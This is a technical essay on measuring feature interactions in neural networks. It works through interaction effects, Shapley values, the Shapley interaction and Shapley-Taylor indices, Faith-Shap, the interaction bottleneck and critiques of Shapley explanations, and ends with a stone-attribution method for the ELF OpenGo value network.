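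Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, call the own effect the "pure" effect and the removal effect the "full" effect, and classify many existing explanation methods by how much of the interactions they include. In one example, they apply a sentiment model to the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" has a negative own effect and a positive removal effect. By the identity, the interactions that involve "but" must therefore be positive in total and larger in magnitude than its own effect, which makes sense because "but" turns the sentence around. The same experiment shows why v(∅) should be reported. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model scored the sentence at about 0.81, but it already scored the fully masked sentence at about 0.54.

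The total contextual effect is the removal effect minus the own effect. Computing it takes four runs of the network, v(N), v(N \ {u}), v({u}) and v(∅), however many units there are. Breaking that total down takes longer because, with n units, 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 sets contain u and at least one other unit. That is 3 sets for three units, 511 for ten, and about 5 × 10⁵⁸ for an image of 196 patches.

Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel in the total. If the complete input in the example scored 3 instead of 4, I(abc) would be −4, and the contextual effect of a would be 4 + 0 − 4 = 0. Its own effect and its removal effect would both be 1, so a would look independent of the other units despite having two strong interactions. Although a large contextual effect proves that a unit interacts with others, a unit with a small one may therefore interact with them too.

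Double counting made the removal effects of f₁ add up to twice its output, but it can also go unnoticed. In the running example, the removal effects sum to 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, which equals the whole output only because two errors cancel. Counting each pair's interaction twice adds 6 too much, and counting the triple's interaction three times subtracts 6 too much. Removing a and c together lowers the score by v(abc) − v(b) = 4, but their separate removal effects add up to only 1 because that sum counts I(abc) = −3 twice.

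### The target unit's effect as a function of the other units

An analyst interested in only one unit can drop all the interactions that don't involve it. Define

D_u(S) = v(S+u) − v(S)

for every set S of the other units. This is the effect of u in context S. In the example, D_a is a function of b and c alone:

| Other units present | none | b | c | bc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_a | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

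We can treat D_a as an output score and compute its interaction effects in the usual way. The value for the empty set is 1, which is a's own effect. The effect of b on D_a is 5 − 1 = 4, which is I(ab), and the effect of c is 1 − 1 = 0, which is I(ac). For b and c together it is 2 − 5 − 1 + 1 = −3, which is I(abc). In general, the effect of a set S on D_u equals I(S+u), which is the effect of S when u is present minus its effect when u is absent. Ren and colleagues list this as the recursive property of the interaction effect.

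This turns the search for a unit's partners into an ordinary attribution problem with one unit fewer. The single-unit effects of D_u are the pairwise interactions of u, and any method that scores single units can be applied to D_u. Each context then requires two network runs instead of one. The scores still depend on the method. On D_a, an own-effect score assigns 4 to b, while an occlusion score assigns it D_a(bc) − D_a(c) = 1. These are the second differences for a and b from the earlier table, the first without c and the second with c.

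Unit u is independent, meaning it has no interactions, if and only if D_u has the same value in every context. Across the four contexts for a, D_a ranges from 1 to 5, so a is not independent.

### AND and OR

Researchers often interpret I(S) as the weight of a logical AND. The effect contributes to the output only if all the units in S are present, so masking any one removes it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "raining cats and dogs", where a language model may need all four words to recognize the meaning "heavy rain". In Go, Zhou and colleagues interpret an interaction effect as the weight of a shape that exists only while all of its stones are on the board.

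Some combinations look more like an OR. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", in which either adjective is enough to make the review negative. They define an OR effect, which enters the output if at least one unit in S is present:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(N \ L), summed over all subsets L of S

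for every non-empty S. Apart from the leading minus sign, this is the AND formula with "kept" and "removed" exchanged. The OR effects also reproduce every output score exactly, if one adds v(∅) to the effects of all sets that share at least one unit with T. For the running example, the two descriptions are:

| Set | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
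| OR effect | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | −3 |

For instance, v(a) is the sum of the OR effects of a, ab, ac and abc, which is 2 − 1 + 3 − 3 = 1. The OR effect of a single unit is its removal effect, and the OR effect of a pair is minus its second difference with all other units present.

Both rows describe the same eight output scores exactly, but a and c have no interaction in one and one of the largest in the other. So a nonzero AND effect does not prove that the network contains an AND mechanism. The choice of description can also make a simple function look complicated. If an output is 1 whenever at least one of ten units is present and 0 otherwise, it has a single OR effect, but all 1,023 non-empty sets have an AND effect of +1 or −1. Li and Zhang therefore split the output score into an AND part and an OR part, and fit the split so that the total size of the effects is small. This can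 shorten the description considerably, but every split reproduces the outputs, so the result depends on the fitting criterion as well as the network.

### What the sign means

Researchers often call a positive interaction effect synergy and a negative one redundancy. That works if both units raise the score on their own. In other cases it can be seriously misleading, as these invented pairs show (with v(∅) = 0):

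| What the two units do | v(i) | v(j) | v(ij) | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words of praise reinforce each other | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| Two words of praise say the same thing | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Two criticisms say the same thing | −2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Two criticisms reinforce each other | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| "Not" reverses "good" | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

"Boring" and "disappointing" belong in the third row. Their interaction effect is positive, although neither word makes the review better or strengthens the other. The second criticism doesn't lower the score any further, so the score is higher than the sum of the two words' separate effects. In the last row the interaction effect is negative, but "not" and "good" aren't redundant.

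The sign also depends on which output score the analyst explains. If Black's advantage in a Go position is the negative of White's, switching from one to the other reverses the sign of every interaction effect, even though the network stays the same. A pair's positive effect is also little guide to what either unit does in the complete input. In the running example, I(bc) is +2, but removing c from the complete input raises the score because I(abc) is −3.

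To conclude that two units help each other, the analyst therefore also has to look at each unit's own effect, and preferably at the second difference in the complete input.

### The same split over a data distribution

Statisticians have used this kind of decomposition since long before neural networks were common. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) writes a function of several inputs as a constant plus one term for each input, each pair, each triple and so on:

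F(x) = f_∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The term for a set S is the average of F with the inputs in S held fixed and the others drawn from the data, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of S. This is the working-upwards recipe with an average in place of a fixed baseline. *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) derives both versions from one formula, in which the analyst either fixes an input at a chosen value or integrates it out. The fixed version is called the anchored decomposition, and *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces it back at least to work by Sobol' in 1969.

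Fumagalli and colleagues show that the interaction effects for one input are exactly the functional ANOVA terms evaluated at that input. A fixed baseline gives the anchored terms, interventional removal gives the averaged terms, and conditional removal gives a third version. To see the difference in the running example, suppose that in the data each unit is present half of the time, independently of the others. For the complete input, the terms are:

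| Set | none | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: unit absent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Average over the data | 1.625 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

Both rows add up to 4. In the second row, the single-unit term of b is no longer 0, because the average includes cases in which a or c is present and can interact with b. The pair a and c has a negative term for the same reason. The averaged terms are the fixed-baseline terms averaged over every baseline in the data, so an analyst with code for a single baseline can estimate them by running it on a random sample of baselines and averaging the results.

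Averaging lets us describe the whole function rather than one input. If the inputs are independent, each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, and *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017) shows how the variance of F then splits into one non-negative share per set of inputs. In the example, the variance of the output is about 3.23, of which the single-unit terms account for about 79% and the interactions for about 21%. With a fixed baseline, by contrast, interactions supply 3 of the 4 points of the complete input's score. Anyone who quotes a percentage for "how much of the model is interaction" should say which calculation it comes from.

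Fumagalli and colleagues applied the variance version to a tree-based model of California house prices. Median income had almost no effect by itself but a strong full effect because of its interactions, particularly with latitude and longitude. Latitude and longitude were each important alone, and their interaction was negative, which the researchers interpreted as redundancy.

When inputs are correlated, the terms overlap, and the shares no longer add up to the variance without extra covariance terms. In another experiment, Fumagalli and colleagues used a known function of three inputs, 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, plus a fourth input that the function ignores. When all four were correlated at 0.9, conditional removal gave all of them, including the ignored one, equally large effects of their own. Their removal effects were small because the other three inputs nearly determined the missing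 one. The explanations with a fixed baseline did not change with the correlation.

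## Averaging over contexts: Shapley values and interaction indices

With ten units, a single unit has 512 contexts and a pair has 256, so analysts usually average over the contexts and report one number per unit or per pair. Different averages weight the contexts differently, so two averages can give the same interaction opposite signs. In any average, positive effects in some contexts can also cancel negative effects in others.

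### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the input units and the winnings are v(N) − v(∅). The analyst starts from the baseline, adds the units one at a time in random order, and notes how much the score changes when unit i arrives. The average change over all orders is the Shapley value:

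φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S+i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S of the other units

The factor in front of the bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. The factors for all sets S of the same size add up to 1/n, so every context size from 0 to n − 1 gets the same total weight.

In the three-unit example from the previous section, the calculation for unit c is:

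| Units already present | none | a | b | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding c | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Share of orders | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The average for c is 2/6 − 1/3 = 0, the same as for a unit that has no effect, although adding c changes the score in two of its four contexts. The same calculation gives 2 for both a and b, even though a adds 1 on its own and b adds nothing.

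A unit's Shapley value is also its own effect plus an equal share of each interaction effect it is involved in. Unit a has an effect of 1 on its own, and its interaction effects are I(ab) = 4, I(ac) = 0 and I(abc) = −3, so its Shapley value is 1 + 4/2 + 0/2 − 3/3 = 2. For c, the shares of I(bc) = 2 and I(abc) = −3 cancel, because 2/2 − 3/3 = 0.

The main argument for this average is a uniqueness theorem. The Shapley value is the only way of scoring single units that satisfies four axioms:

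- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two units that have the same effect in every context get the same score.
- Linearity: if one output score is the sum of two others, so are its Shapley values.
- Dummy: a unit that never changes the output score gets 0.

Under the dummy axiom, a unit that does nothing gets a score of 0, but a unit with a score of 0 may still affect the output substantially, as c does. The Shapley value is suited to dividing a total, for instance to list how much each of ten medical measurements contributed to a risk score.

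### The Shapley interaction index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, trace the first extension to pairs back to Guillermo Owen's work of 1972. Grabisch and Roubens generalised it to larger sets in 1999. For a pair, this Shapley interaction index is an average of the second differences Δᵢⱼ(T) over all contexts T:

Σ |T|! (n − 2 − |T|)! / (n − 1)! × Δᵢⱼ(T)

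Again, every context size gets the same total weight. (For a set of s units, n − s replaces n − 2, n − s + 1 replaces n − 1, and the corresponding alternating sum replaces the second difference.)

The index is the change in one unit's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present. The Shapley value of a is 1 when b is always absent and 3.5 when b is always present, so the index for a and b is 2.5. This is also the average of their two second differences, 4 and 1. The index is −1.5 for a and c and 0.5 for b and c, so c interacts with both other units, in opposite directions.

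Grabisch and Roubens showed that only this index satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and a recursive axiom, which requires the pair scores to follow from the single scores in the way just described. The index does not satisfy efficiency, because the Shapley values already add up to the whole output of 4 and the three pair scores add another 1.5.

Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw. In one of their examples, the function is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + r·x₁x₂x₃, with all inputs equal to 1 and baseline 0. The index gives each of the three pairs r/2, for a total of 1.5r, whereas one would expect the pairs to share r. For a product of n inputs, the total is n/2 times the expected value. Because this factor depends on n, no fixed correction removes the excess.

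An analyst can restore the sum by subtracting half of each unit's pair scores from its Shapley value. In this example the single terms then become 1 − r/6, which is negative if r is above 6, although each unit plainly adds 1 by itself. (The paper gives 1 − r/3, but with that value the terms would not add up to the output of 3 + r.)

Their other example is a majority vote, which outputs 1 if at least half of the units are present. The pairwise index is zero for every pair. With three voters, the index averages two second differences that cancel: +1 when the third voter is absent, because the pair then needs both votes for a majority, and −1 when the third is present, because either vote then suffices.

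### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues' own index keeps efficiency and drops the recursive axiom. The analyst first chooses the order of the explanation, meaning here the largest set that gets a score. At order 2, each single unit gets its own effect and each pair gets

(2/n) Σ Δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, |T|), summed over all contexts T

where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| units from n − 1. This is the second difference in the context of the units that come before both i and j in a random order, averaged over all orders. Small contexts are more common in such a draw, so they get more weight. In the example, the weights are 2/3 without the third unit and 1/3 with it.

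The pair scores are 3 for ab, −1 for ac and 1 for bc, and the single terms are 1, 0 and 0. All six sum to 4. Each pair score is the pair's interaction effect (4, 0 and 2, respectively) plus a third of I(abc) = −3. An additional axiom, interaction distribution, requires this result. Under this axiom, an interaction among more units than the chosen order cannot affect the score of any set smaller than that order, so its effect is divided among the largest sets the explanation includes.

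The name comes from the Taylor series. If each unit is present with probability t, independently of the others, the expected score in the example is

g(t) = t + 6t² − 3t³

which rises from 0 at t = 0 to 4 at t = 1. The slope at t = 0 is 1, the sum of the own effects. The remaining 3 is the remainder of the series, and the index divides it among the pairs.

Dhamdhere and colleagues found negation in a network that rates film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction between two words accounted for 0.778 of the total change in score. In another example, "both" strengthened "inspiring" by 0.1 of the total. More surprisingly, "crisp" counted for more because it followed the "A" that opened the review, an interaction worth 0.48 even though "A" had almost no effect of its own. In a question-answering network, "percentage" in a question interacted with "percent"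 in the passage, which seems sensible.

Because the computation grows exponentially with the number of units, they first picked out the most influential words with a single-unit method and then measured interactions only among those. This shortcut risks missing interactions, because a unit with a low individual score can still interact with others. If we selected units in the running example by Shapley value, we would discard c, and with it the interaction of b and c.

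### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that the Shapley-Taylor index loads too much onto the largest sets. Their alternative starts from another property of the Shapley values: they are the coefficients of the best additive approximation to v. For every set of kept units, one predicts the output score by adding up the scores of those units, and the Shapley values minimise a weighted sum of the squared errors. The predictions must match v(∅) and v(N) exactly. Faith-Shap adds terms for pairs, or for all sets up to a chosen order ℓ, and fits them in the same way:

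minimise Σ w(T) × [v(T) − Σ E(S)]²

The outer sum runs over all sets T, and the inner sum over the subsets S of T with at most ℓ units. E(S) is the score of S. With the same weights w as for Shapley values, the result is the only index of this regression type that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency.

With three units, the six partial inputs (those that keep one or two units) carry equal weight, so the fit can be done by hand. In any second-order model with v(∅) = 0, the score for abc equals the sum of the three pairs' scores minus the sum of the three single scores. In the example that is 8 − 1 = 7, but the real score is 4. Raising each single score by 0.5 and lowering each pair's score by 0.5 removes the difference of 3 with the smallest total squared change. The Faith-Shap terms are then 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for the units and 2.5, −1.5 and 0.5 for the pairs.

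| Score | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 0 | – | – | – | 4 |
| Shapley interaction index | – | – | – | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

The pair scores of Faith-Shap and the interaction index agree here only because there are three units. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, write Faith-Shap as the interaction effect of a set plus a correction from all larger sets that exceed the order. From their formula, one can work out how much of a larger set's interaction effect each pair inside it receives:

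| Units in the larger set | Interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.055 |

Faith-Shap assigns the 45 pairs in a set of ten a total of about 2.45 times the set's effect, so the single terms have to be negative to compensate. Dhamdhere and colleagues' complaints about the interaction index therefore partly apply to Faith-Shap too. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + r·x₁x₂x₃, Faith-Shap gives the same single terms as the interaction index, 1 − r/6. For a majority vote among three, it gives each voter 1/3 and each pair 0.

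### Which index to use

The differences make more sense if we use each set of scores to predict the network's output on partial inputs:

| Units kept | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| From Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| From Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| From Faith-Shap | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

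The squared errors add up to 7 for the Shapley values, 3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1.5 for Faith-Shap. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single units but has an error of 1 on every pair, while Faith-Shap spreads the error evenly.

Faith-Shap is therefore the best choice for a short description that predicts what the network does when parts of the input are missing. Its terms for single units are fitted coefficients, though, and don't necessarily equal the units' own effects. Unit b adds nothing when it is the only unit present, but its term is 2 in an explanation of order 1, 0.5 at order 2 and 0 at order 3.

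Shapley-Taylor at order 2 or above is better for separating what a unit does alone from what it does in combination, the goal Ling and colleagues had in Go, because its single terms are the own effects. At order 2, half the sum of a unit's pair scores gives the rest of its Shapley value. For c, that is half of −1 + 1, or 0. These pair scores also include interactions among three or more units, so a large one does not prove that the two units interact on their own.

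The Shapley interaction index is useful for ranking a unit's partners by how much they change its average effect, but it should not appear in a breakdown of the output. For a question about one particular input as it stands, the second difference with all other units present is a more direct measure than any of these averages. For a and b, that difference is 1, well below all three of their pair scores.

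### Keeping context sizes apart

A less drastic compression averages only over contexts of the same size. For a pair i and j, the multi-order index, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, is

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = average of Δᵢⱼ(S) over all contexts S with exactly m units

Here the order m is the number of other units present with the pair. With n units in total, m runs from 0, where all the others are at baseline, to n − 2, where all the others are present. For the majority vote among three, separating the orders shows that the interaction changes sign with context: I⁽⁰⁾ is +1 and I⁽¹⁾ is −1, which the interaction index averages to 0.

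The plain average of I⁽ᵐ⁾ over all m is the Shapley interaction index. Deng and colleagues also prove in their 2021 paper that the output score is v(∅) plus all own effects plus a weighted sum of the I⁽ᵐ⁾ over all pairs and orders. These weights decrease linearly with m and are the same as those of second-order Shapley-Taylor. The related Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight. With 196 patches, more than 99% of a pair's contexts contain between 40% and 60% of the other patches, so the Banzhaf index depends almost entirely on those contexts.

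A pair's own interaction effect is part of its second difference in every context, so a high order does not mean a complex interaction. If two units interact only with each other, through a simple product, I⁽ᵐ⁾ is the same at every order.

### Weak interactions at middling context sizes

Deng and colleagues used the index to compare networks in 2021, and Deng, Ren and colleagues extended the comparison in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (December 2025). They took the absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾, averaged it over pairs and inputs, and divided the result by its mean over all orders. Plotted against order, this measure formed a U-shaped curve in nearly every kind of network they tried. Interactions were usually strong with fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the units as context, and weak at around 50%.

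The networks included convolutional networks such as AlexNet and ResNet, five vision transformers, five networks for 3D point clouds, four language models (including BERT), and small networks for tabular data. The shape appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and then persisted.

An image has too many contexts to average over all of them, so the researchers in the 2021 paper took samples. They used 50 correctly classified images, with 200 pairs of patches in each image and 100 random contexts for each pair and order. They chose pairs whose patches lay within two patches of each other, because neighbours tend to interact more strongly, and used the average pixel value as the baseline. When they repeated the sampling, the estimates differed by less than 5% with new contexts and less than 10% with new pairs. This suggests that the curves are reproducible for nearby patches, but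 it leaves open how distant ones behave.

Their explanation is contextual variability, the number u(m) = C(n − 2, m) of different contexts that a pair has at order m. There is only one empty context and only one with everything else present, but an enormous number in between. Each context contributes its own gradient to training. If these gradients point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel in the average, so the network learns little about middling contexts. Deng and colleagues derive a learning strength proportional to

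(n − m − 1) / √u(m)

This requires the gradients to average to zero and to be independent across contexts. Independence is doubtful, since two contexts that differ in one patch will usually produce similar gradients. The text of the 2025 paper describes the strength as inversely proportional to u(m), but the formula contains the square root of u(m).

The formula fits the measured curves only after the researchers replace n with a much smaller number, n′. Without this change, it would make interactions in an image of 196 patches about 10²⁹ times weaker at the middle order than at order 0, too weak for any experiment to detect. The researchers justify the smaller number on the grounds that a network's internal features are highly redundant. That may be right, and dependence among the gradients would have a similar effect. But because n′ is adjustable, the match between the curves supports the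 theory less strongly than it appears to.

A more basic problem is that the strength measure takes the absolute value after averaging over contexts. If a pair's second difference is +1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half, the measure is zero, even though the pair interacts in every context. Averaging can also produce a U-shaped curve without any learning. If we replaced the network's outputs with independent dice rolls, the typical size of the average of u(m) independent second differences would shrink as 1/√u(m), so the curve would be high at both ends and low in the middle.

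The published image curves have wider arms than random values would produce, so they are not just noise. But a weak average interaction doesn't show that networks fail to combine two patches when half of the image is visible, because positive and negative interactions in different contexts could cancel. The interaction would have to be weak in each context, which could be checked by taking the absolute value of each second difference before averaging.

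The researchers also trained networks to favour particular orders, by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises the difference between outputs on smaller and larger sets of kept units. Some of the results, with the first two columns for AlexNet on small photographs (the CIFAR-10 data set) and the last for a five-layer network on census data:

| Contexts favoured in training | Training loss | Test loss minus training loss | Accuracy under adversarial attack |
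|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.093 | 0.384 | 42.40% |
| None in particular | 0.004 | 0.580 | 38.22% |
| Middling | – | – | 15.93% |
| Large | 0.004 | 0.761 | 7.31% |

Networks that favoured small contexts fitted their training data less closely, lost less on new data and better withstood adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to cause a wrong answer. The attack results come from the 2021 paper, where the additional terms had ten times as much weight for the small- and medium-context networks as for the large-context one, so the comparison varies both the order and the strength of the intervention.

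Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.52% with normal training and 86.65% when trained to favour middling contexts. Networks can evidently learn such interactions with little loss of accuracy if the training objective encourages it, so "bottleneck" describes a tendency of ordinary training rather than a limit on what networks can represent.

### Does a Shapley average answer a definite question?

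*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that the Shapley value fails as a general measure of feature importance. Mathematically, applying the cooperative game behind the Shapley value to input features introduces properties that may not match what one expects of an explanation. The paper also compares Shapley explanations with accounts of what people want from explanations, and finds that the game does not suit its proposed uses. It advises against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

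Three papers from 2023 make this criticism more concrete for functions with yes-or-no inputs. They count an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of input values that guarantee the prediction whatever the other inputs are. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant input can have a Shapley value of 0 and an irrelevant one a non-zero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables.

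An irrelevant input can have a non-zero Shapley value, even in a function of two inputs. Let f be 0 if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and 1 otherwise, and explain the output at (1, 1). Only x₁ is relevant, because x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 by itself and x₂ = 1 does not. If we replace removed inputs with 0 or 1 at random, v(∅) is 0.75, v({1}) is 1, v({2}) is 0.5 and v({1,2}) is 1. The Shapley values are then 0.375 for x₁ and −0.125 for x₂.

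The −0.125 is calculated correctly. When x₁ is unknown, learning that x₂ = 1 lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5, and the Shapley value gives that context a weight of one half. But x₁ is 1 in the input being explained, and x₂ makes no difference when x₁ = 1. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem comes from averaging over all contexts, because any group of players may form in a game, whereas an explanation should leave out some sets of features. It concludes that every tool built on Shapley values is fundamentally flawed.

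That conclusion goes too far. The proofs establish that such functions exist, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* itself leaves the question of how they are distributed to future research. More importantly, the proofs show that Shapley values do not measure relevance in this particular sense, and someone dividing credit may not need to measure it. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and that no method is free of assumptions. Defending the Shapley value against refutation in this way means giving up the claim that a high value simply means "important".

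Tsai and colleagues' regression shows that Shapley values are the scores, one per unit, whose sums best predict the network's outputs on partial inputs. This precise interpretation is a better reply to the objection that the average has no definite meaning. The predictions can still be poor. In the running example, the best additive scores predict an output of 2 for unit b alone, but the actual output is 0. An analyst who reports Shapley values can also report these prediction errors, along with the lowest and highest effect found for each unit. For c, the Shapley value is 0 and the effects range from −1 to 2.

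## The 2019 method: finding a Go stone's partners in a value network

The indices in the previous section all compare a network's outputs on altered inputs, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of units. Ling and colleagues instead looked inside the network for the partners of one unit, the stone a player had just placed. They first estimated which region of the board mattered most for the new stone, to narrow the search. Then they found the neurons whose activations the stone changed and traced those neurons back to the other stones on the board.

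### The network and the target stone

The network comes from ELF OpenGo, Facebook AI Research's open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero and its successor, AlphaZero. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that an early version, trained in April 2018, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Ling and colleagues cite the 2018 release, so they probably examined this version. The network is a residual network with 20 blocks of two convolutional layers each. Its skip connections carry one layer's output past the next few layers and add it to a later layer's output.

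The network has a policy output, which rates the possible moves, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning. The program combines both with a tree search that explores continuations. Ling and colleagues explain only the value, measured before the final sigmoid, because it shows most directly how the program evaluates a position. They acknowledge that the program's strength relies heavily on the policy and the search. An appendix to *ELF OpenGo* supports this. When a wrong setting accidentally made the value output train much faster than the policy output, the program reached only about amateur dan level (dan are the ranks of advanced players) and then improved extremely slowly.

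An explanation of the value shows how the network evaluates the position after a move, which is only part of why the program would choose that move. The abstract's claim that the method "successfully disentangled the rationale of each move" would therefore be too strong even if every measurement were right.

The descriptions of the output also differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AlphaGo Zero as taking 17 binary maps of the board and returning a single value for the position. Ling and colleagues write in a footnote that the value network takes the current position and the previous seven and returns a value for each, and that they use the value for the current position. The footnote may simply be worded wrongly, but anyone repeating the analysis would need to know which value they explained.

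Choosing the newest stone is convenient because it appears only in the current position, so the analyst can remove it without editing the earlier positions. The value describes the chances of the player to move, so the scores before and after a move describe opposite sides and can't be compared directly. Ling and colleagues discuss their results in terms of Black's chance of winning, but they don't describe how they converted the scores.

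### Stage 1: which region of the board

The first stage uses distillation to train several networks, the students, to reproduce the output of the value network, the teacher. Each student receives only a square region of the board. Four students cover overlapping 13 × 13 regions at the corners, and nine cover overlapping 10 × 10 regions arranged three by three. Each larger region contains 47% of the board's 361 points, and each smaller one contains 28%.

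The students have the same architecture as the value network except for the output, but their input is only two maps, one of the white stones and one of the black. The four larger students share all their parameters, so they are in effect one network applied to four corners. Ling and colleagues rotate each region so that the corner of the board is always at the top left, and they train the network to minimise the squared difference between its output and the value network's score for the whole board. They don't expect a perfect match, because each student's input covers only part of the position.

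A further network, g, receives all the regions of one size and assigns a weight αᵢ to each student. The weights depend on the position, because the same region can matter in one game and not in another. Let Δŷ be the change in the value network's score when the target stone changes, and Δyᵢ the change in the output of student i. The researchers train g to minimise

Σ (Δŷ − Σ αᵢ Δyᵢ)²

where the outer sum runs over board positions and the inner one over students. The score of a region is

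sᵢ = |αᵢ Δyᵢ|

Suppose the new stone changes the value network's score by 0.6 and the outputs of two students by 0.5 and 0.2. If g gives the students weights of 1 and 0.5, the weighted changes are 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. The first student's region therefore has the higher score. The highest-scoring region of each size goes on to the second stage.

For many stones, the layout of the regions determines which region the method selects, whatever the value network has learned. A student's output can't change if the target stone lies outside its region, so that region scores 0. Of the 361 points, 144 lie in only one of the 13 × 13 regions, and 81 lie in only one of the 10 × 10 regions. For a stone on one of these points, the method selects the only region that contains it.

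Where regions overlap, the weights are ambiguous. If the value network's score changes by 0.6 and two students' outputs change by 0.3 each, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit that position perfectly, but they give different region scores: (0.3, 0.3), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6). Training on many positions will produce some compromise, but the objective doesn't favour the region that contains the stone's partners.

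The region score also includes the stone's own effect, so a stone that interacted with nothing could still have a large Δyᵢ, and its region would score highly. The first stage therefore estimates which parts of the board can be used to predict the stone's effect. This helps narrow the search but does not yet measure interaction.

### Stage 2: which stones in the region

The second stage runs on three networks: the two selected students and the value network itself. It starts by working out how much each neuron contributes to the output score, going backwards from the output, which has a contribution of 1. Take a neuron that computes o = Σ xⱼwⱼ + b before its ReLU and has the contribution C. If o is positive, its j-th input receives

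C × xⱼwⱼ / (o + max(−b, 0))

Each input's share is proportional to what it adds to the neuron's sum. The inputs receive all of C if the bias is negative, but if it is positive, the bias receives the fraction b/o. A neuron with o ≤ 0 has no contribution because the ReLU outputs zero. If an input feeds several neurons, its contribution is the sum of its shares from all of them. Ling and colleagues developed this rule from an earlier technique by Shrikumar and colleagues. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, can easily be folded into the weights and the bias.

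The rule for skip connections is less clear. As printed, it passes a later neuron's whole contribution back along the skip connection and adds whatever comes back through the layers in between. The paper doesn't specify how to split the contribution where the two routes meet. If all of it goes back along both routes, the total doubles at every such point, and the contributions are no longer shares of the output score.

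Next, the researchers compare the activations with and without the target stone. In a chosen layer, they multiply each neuron's contribution by the relative change in its activation:

C̃ = C × |o − o_before| / o if o > 0, and C̃ = 0 otherwise

Here o is the activation with the new stone and o_before is the activation without it. (The paper's text swaps these labels, but "before" only makes sense for the position without the stone.) The method then passes C̃ back to the board by the same rule as before. The amount that reaches another stone is that stone's score as a partner. The aim is to find stones that feed the neurons the target affects, rather than stones that matter for any reason.

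The method does this from convolutional layers 1, 3, 5 and 7 and adds the four maps. It then normalises the summed map from each of the three networks and adds the results.

The choice of layers limits how far away a partner can be. With filters of 3 × 3 points, the standard size in AlphaGo Zero's design, a neuron in layer l responds to points up to l lines away. The target and a partner that share such a neuron are therefore at most 2l lines apart, so the limits for the four layers are 2, 6, 10 and 14 lines. This gives the sum a built-in bias towards nearby stones, because a stone next to the target can score in all four maps, while one 12 lines away can score only in the last.

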